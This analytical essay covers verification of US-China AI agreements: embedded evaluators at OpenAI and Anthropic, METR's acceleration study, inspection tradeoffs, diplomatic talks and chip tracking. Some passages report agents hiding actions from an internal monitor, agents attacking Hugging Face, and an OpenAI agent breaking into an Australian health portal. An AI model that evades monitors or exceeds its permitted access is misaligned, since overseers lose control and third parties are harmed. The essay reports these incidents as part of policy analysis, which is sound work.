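UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with removing it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its inspectors to leave. Anthropic also has two lower levels of access, and at the lowest an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish.

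### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI tested embedding outside researchers before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public.

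In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research would look for signs that models were trying to undermine their developers' control. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce would review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

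The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

| | OpenAI pilot, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Two researchers, three weeks | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Tools comparable to those of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff |
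| Publication | Broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI removed | Own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports, with a right to explain their limits |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right matters most for interviews, because Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

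Several researchers say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

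In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That would be the central question for an agreement between states. An evaluator may learn a great deal about a model's behaviour without being able to tell whether the company followed the rules.

Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the episode weakens the case for relying on interviews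 and whistleblowers, which are two of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' design. Employees in a secret state project would have much more to fear than employees of an American company speaking to evaluators whom their employer invited.

### A speed-up that chip counts would miss

METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an evaluator can add to compute monitoring. The study was separate from the embedded-evaluator scheme and had begun earlier. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

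METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

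If that is right, a verifier who watched only the company's chips could have missed the change. A notice agreement based on FLOP would still have revealed the large training runs, but not that each year of work was now producing about two years' worth of improvement. An agreement on the pace of automated research would need evidence of the rate of improvement, which currently comes from people who can see inside the company.

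METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a useful result for an outside inspection because METR found a difference between what the company had published and what its internal data showed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

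METR's study is also the closest of these cases to an outside check on a company's compute. However, METR was studying the speed of research and used data that Anthropic supplied. An audit of Anthropic's FLOP totals would compare them with separate evidence, such as chip inventories or electricity records.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed from the published report a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but he thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up would make the risks worse. Anthropic also considers compute and training details too commercially sensitive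 to publish. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Americans who know METR's record may be willing to do so, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept the word of an American non-profit about an American company.

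## Secrecy, sovereignty and the talks between the United States and China

METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, even though both organisations are American. A government that opened its data centres to a rival's inspectors would have much more to protect than Anthropic did, including military and intelligence work. The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, but they have not publicly explained how either could check that the other was keeping its promises.

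### Enough access for one side, too much for the other

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because inspection conflicts with secrecy. As Daley summarises their argument in War on the Rocks, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot establish whether the rival is complying and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and prohibited work go on side by side, as would be the case in many data centres.

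An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and tolerable for the host. A small example with invented numbers shows how easily that can fail. Suppose that a state which cheats undetected gains 30 points compared with complying, while a state that its rival catches loses 20. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating pays on average when:

*30 × (1 − p) > 20 × p*

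This is true whenever *p* is below 60%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 points to each side, so neither will accept inspections that expose secrets worth more than that. The two governments can choose from four levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Access (invented figures) | Chance of detection | Cost of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | 30% | 1 |
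| Inspectors count chips and check cables | 50% | 4 |
| Both sides rerun sampled jobs in a guarded room | 70% | 8 |
| Inspectors read any file they choose | 90% | 25 |

Only the guarded room works. Chip counts are tolerable but would not deter cheating. Unlimited reading would deter it, but would do more harm than the agreement is worth. If one country also used its data centres for intelligence work, so that the reruns did it 12 points of harm instead of 8, no level of access would be acceptable, even though both governments want the agreement and neither plans to cheat.

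Several changes could make the deal viable. Better ways of hiding secrets during a rerun might bring the loss from exposure back below 10. A frightening accident might raise the value of the agreement to 15. Harsher penalties would help too. If a cheat lost 40 points when caught instead of 20, cheating would no longer be worthwhile once *p* passed 43%, and chip counts would be enough. However, a great power may doubt that its rival would impose such a penalty. Real governments would also have to guess all these numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate its loss from exposure to get lighter inspections.

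### What a rival can infer from harmless data

Supporters of verification hope that technology will let states see more while intruding less. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that the right tools would let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Part of this hope is well founded. If better satellite searches raised the chance of detection in the table's first row from 30% to 65%, the two governments could reach an agreement at a cost of one point. The agreement would account for little of that point, since a rival can photograph a building from orbit without one.

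Daley accepts this but calls it "only half of the ledger". The software that finds a prohibited training run can also draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless when the host handed it over. Reports on total chip use over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and data on electricity use, hiring and parts orders to estimate when the next model is due. The host also has to consider what the rival might learn from the stored data years later, with better AI.

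In the example, better analysis might raise the chance of detection through chip counts from 50% to 65%, which would be enough to deter cheating. But if it also raised the harm from exposure from 4 points to 11, the host would refuse. This is why Daley says that the problems of verification in AI are linked, so that solving one can make another worse. Any remaining doubt also gives domestic opponents of an agreement a reason to demand even more access.

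Less detailed or later reports would protect the host's secrets, but they would also make cheating easier to hide. A site that reported its chip-hours once a year would reveal little about the timing of its experiments, but the 26-day run in the earlier example would be over long before the report arrived. Under a notice agreement, the timing of a large run is what the host has to disclose.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability", which extends an idea of Vaynman's. Under this requirement, the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's rerun facility is an attempt at this, because both sides can see exactly what leaves the room and the verifier holds only hashes. But the number and timing of the hashes might show when a site is busy.

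Daley considers it conjecture that such filtering could withstand a hostile state, and the experiments so far give no reason to disagree. The optimistic view has the most support for things a verifier can measure from outside, such as the size of a building, and the least for the content of a computation, which contains the secrets.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The previous official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new talks began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on diplomats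 and White House staff instead of institutions with technical expertise and authority over AI models.

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no statement of its own. The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two teams, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

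Trump and Xi met again in Washington a few days later. The White House said they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems smarter than humans.

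On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

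On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

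United Daily News reports that both governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. The newspaper published this before that date, so its report is evidence that the talks were planned, but not that they took place.

None of the agreements in these reports includes inspections, chip counts or any other check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with the military pledge. Monitoring would be very hard, because an inspector would have to look inside a command system to learn whether a person or a program makes the decision. The incident channel avoids this problem because each government reports its own accidents. It could show whether the two countries will share embarrassing news, but not whether either would let the other check for accidents it hadn't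 reported.

The governments also disagree about who should set the rules. In late September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and promised to continue the talks with Washington, according to Xinhua. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. His joint guardrails are compatible with that position if the two countries run them without an international body. In the Uppsala database of arms control treaties, the parties to two-state treaties nearly always inspect each other directly, without such a body.

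### The missing institutions

Even the incident channel needs arrangements that neither country fully has in place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

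Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has much wider powers over technology companies, but it has divided those powers among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

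The American testing centre knows the most about evaluating frontier models, but it works with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot block a release. The security agencies have more authority but less experience of testing models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In a partial exception, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, to see whether the models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. This shows that a government and a company can examine a model together under strict secrecy, though the two were on the same side.

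To close the gap, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, modelled on an existing forum for military talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants safe places for scientists from both countries to meet, because researchers worry that taking part could make it harder to travel or cause trouble for their institutions.

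These steps would help with verification even though none is a form of inspection. A government that cannot get accurate reports from its own companies cannot accurately declare their training runs to a rival. The rival might then mistake a bureaucratic failure for cheating.

### The pacing letter and Washington's answer

The request to "pace" AI that the Institute for Progress assessed in August came from an open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". The AI company employees who signed it warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon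 as possible.

The signatories know the technology well, and many would probably lose money in a slowdown, so their warning deserves attention. But they chose to sign, so the letter does not show what share of AI researchers agree with them. The companies' support could also have more than one motive, because a rule that slowed every developer equally would reduce the danger but also help the leaders keep their position.

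On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the two governments to discuss pacing, notes that this leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change American policy. If distrust of China is the real obstacle, reliable verification would remove it. But Bessent also said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and even perfect verification would not remove that reason for refusing to slow down.

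Washington's suggestions have been more modest. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the United States had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

Around the same time, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television set out two principles for the talks, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two countries should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met most of the second demand, because several states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. This assessment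 is generous to the United States, because the audits are more than a year away and the outside evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic are there by invitation.

Meeting the demand for a clear definition of a security threat would help inspectors. They can check whether a training run passed 10^26 FLOP, but they can't check whether it was "dangerous" unless the two sides have agreed what that means. A narrow definition would also give inspectors less of an excuse to look at commercial secrets.

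If the governments cannot agree on joint rules, they could still improve safety separately. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this kind of approach "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic. If each country regulates only its own companies, neither has to admit foreign inspectors, but they also can't be sure what the other is doing. Bessent gave this worry as his reason not to pause.

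### Chips that answer to a foreign government

Chips that report their location would make verification much easier, but both China and Nvidia have objected to such features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had hidden functions that could track it or switch it off. American lawmakers had been calling for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied this about its chips, and its chief security officer wrote that week that chips should never have built-in "kill switches", because hackers and hostile states could find and use them. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls.

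A chip can answer a timed signal for a location check without giving anyone the power to shut it off, and an agreement could require only that check. But it is hard to prove to the owner that the chip contains nothing else, since even experts cannot fully inspect a modern processor. Chinese officials would also have to consider that a later American government might demand more.

The United States and China distrust each other's technology well beyond chips. Xiao reports that the United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters, which link solar panels and batteries to the grid. China's national vulnerability database described a weakness in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Neither country is likely to accept a verification device that the other designed alone.

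Export controls add to the strain. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This addressed a large gap in the earlier rules. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

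Xiao had advised both governments in September not to introduce new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The new rules came three days before the Shenzhen summit and 11 days before the planned AI talks. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and other critical minerals, so the dispute had not ended the trade truce by then.

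Tighter controls may also make American tracking less useful. Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, as they try to develop their own. As American chips make up a smaller share of China's supply, the United States will need China's consent to count more of the chips there.

### A joint research agenda

Most of the verification designs described so far come from American and European groups. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is an exception because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. It draws on past cooperation between the United States and China and examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but it could be replaced with a claim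 that a company has started no run above 10^26 FLOP without giving notice, which a verifier could test by looking for evidence of such a run.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to correspond roughly to the methods in earlier sections:

| Approach | Methods that would seem to fit | What the host would worry about |
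|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Audits, interviews and embedded evaluators | People remember what they see |
| Proof-based | Re-execution and cryptographic proofs | The system may leak more than the answer |
| Infrastructure-based | Chip registers, power meters and network taps | The data may reveal the size and pace of national projects |

The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both trust, because each side will distrust a device it did not help design. Joint research would require them to share knowledge about the checking equipment, but not about their best models.

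Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. Their paper is evidence that researchers from both countries can agree on what to study, but it does not commit either government to accepting inspectors.

### Would the leader bargain?

A country that expects to win the race for advanced AI may see no reason to negotiate, as Daley concedes. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

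The case for bargaining anyway depends on how secure the American lead is. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States might therefore get better terms now than later. Fist and colleagues want it to extend its lead, partly to gain more leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead would also reduce America's need for an agreement, and China could easily mistake an effort to gain leverage for an attempt at dominance. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

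Even a country confident of its lead in AI has reason to negotiate about accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and Xiao reports that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain them. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably fears an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one. The two countries can share an interest in preventing accidents without agreeing on who should lead. That interest is enough to support an incident channel, but a limit on training would require the leading country to give up much more.

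### Is inspection just espionage?

Even inspectors who are not spies learn things their governments want to know. Both the test-ban talks and the INF Treaty faced this problem. An AI inspector might learn about a new training method worth billions of dollars and could not forget it afterwards.

Governments have nevertheless accepted this risk when they could limit what inspectors saw and gained the same access in return. Equal access may still expose one country more than the other. Epoch AI's public catalogue already shows the size of many American data centres, so a chip count would probably reveal more new information about China than about the United States. Examining the content of computations would probably expose more valuable secrets in the country with better methods, which American officials believe is their own. Negotiators might be able to trade one kind of access for the other,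 but an agreement that relied on only one kind would look unfair to one side.

### Who controls the controls?

Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments each stop AI chips anywhere. A government could misuse that power in a trade dispute or against a domestic opponent, and a hacker who stole a government's key could do enormous damage. Requiring both governments' keys to stop a chip could prevent either from abusing the power alone, but a state caught cheating could then refuse to use its key. A register with inspections avoids this problem because it includes no means of stopping chips, although it leaves enforcement to governments.

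Verification could also give large companies too much power. Fist and colleagues say that new AI policies should avoid creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few firms. Large companies can afford inspectors, secure buildings and detailed records more easily than small ones. A high compute threshold would spare most small companies these expenses, because they would never reach it.

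Critics also fear that chip control could become a system for watching ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten's defence of Plan A replies that the rules apply to chip factories, buyers and data centres, not to phones or laptops. This is convincing if verifiers only count chips, because serial numbers don't show what anyone writes, but less so if they check content by sampling prompts and answers, which would include private conversations.

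The danger of surveillance also grows as AI methods improve, because a given capability then takes fewer chips. Governments determined to control that capability would eventually have to monitor many universities and small companies. They could prevent this by setting a permanent minimum cluster size for the rules, but they would then have to accept that the capability will spread.

### Countries outside the room

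An agreement between Washington and Beijing would affect many countries that had no part in writing it. Australia, for instance, has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not by itself give Australia warning of the next such incident.

American and Chinese companies own more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so the two governments could reach most of its owners. Starting with two countries could also produce an agreement faster than a large conference would. But many of those companies' chips are in other countries, and Daley says a real agreement would depend on the states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity.

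Some of these states would have considerable bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, have suppliers that AI chip production depends on. A country with no data centres or chip factories would have much less influence, although an accident that began in a foreign laboratory could still harm its hospitals and power stations.
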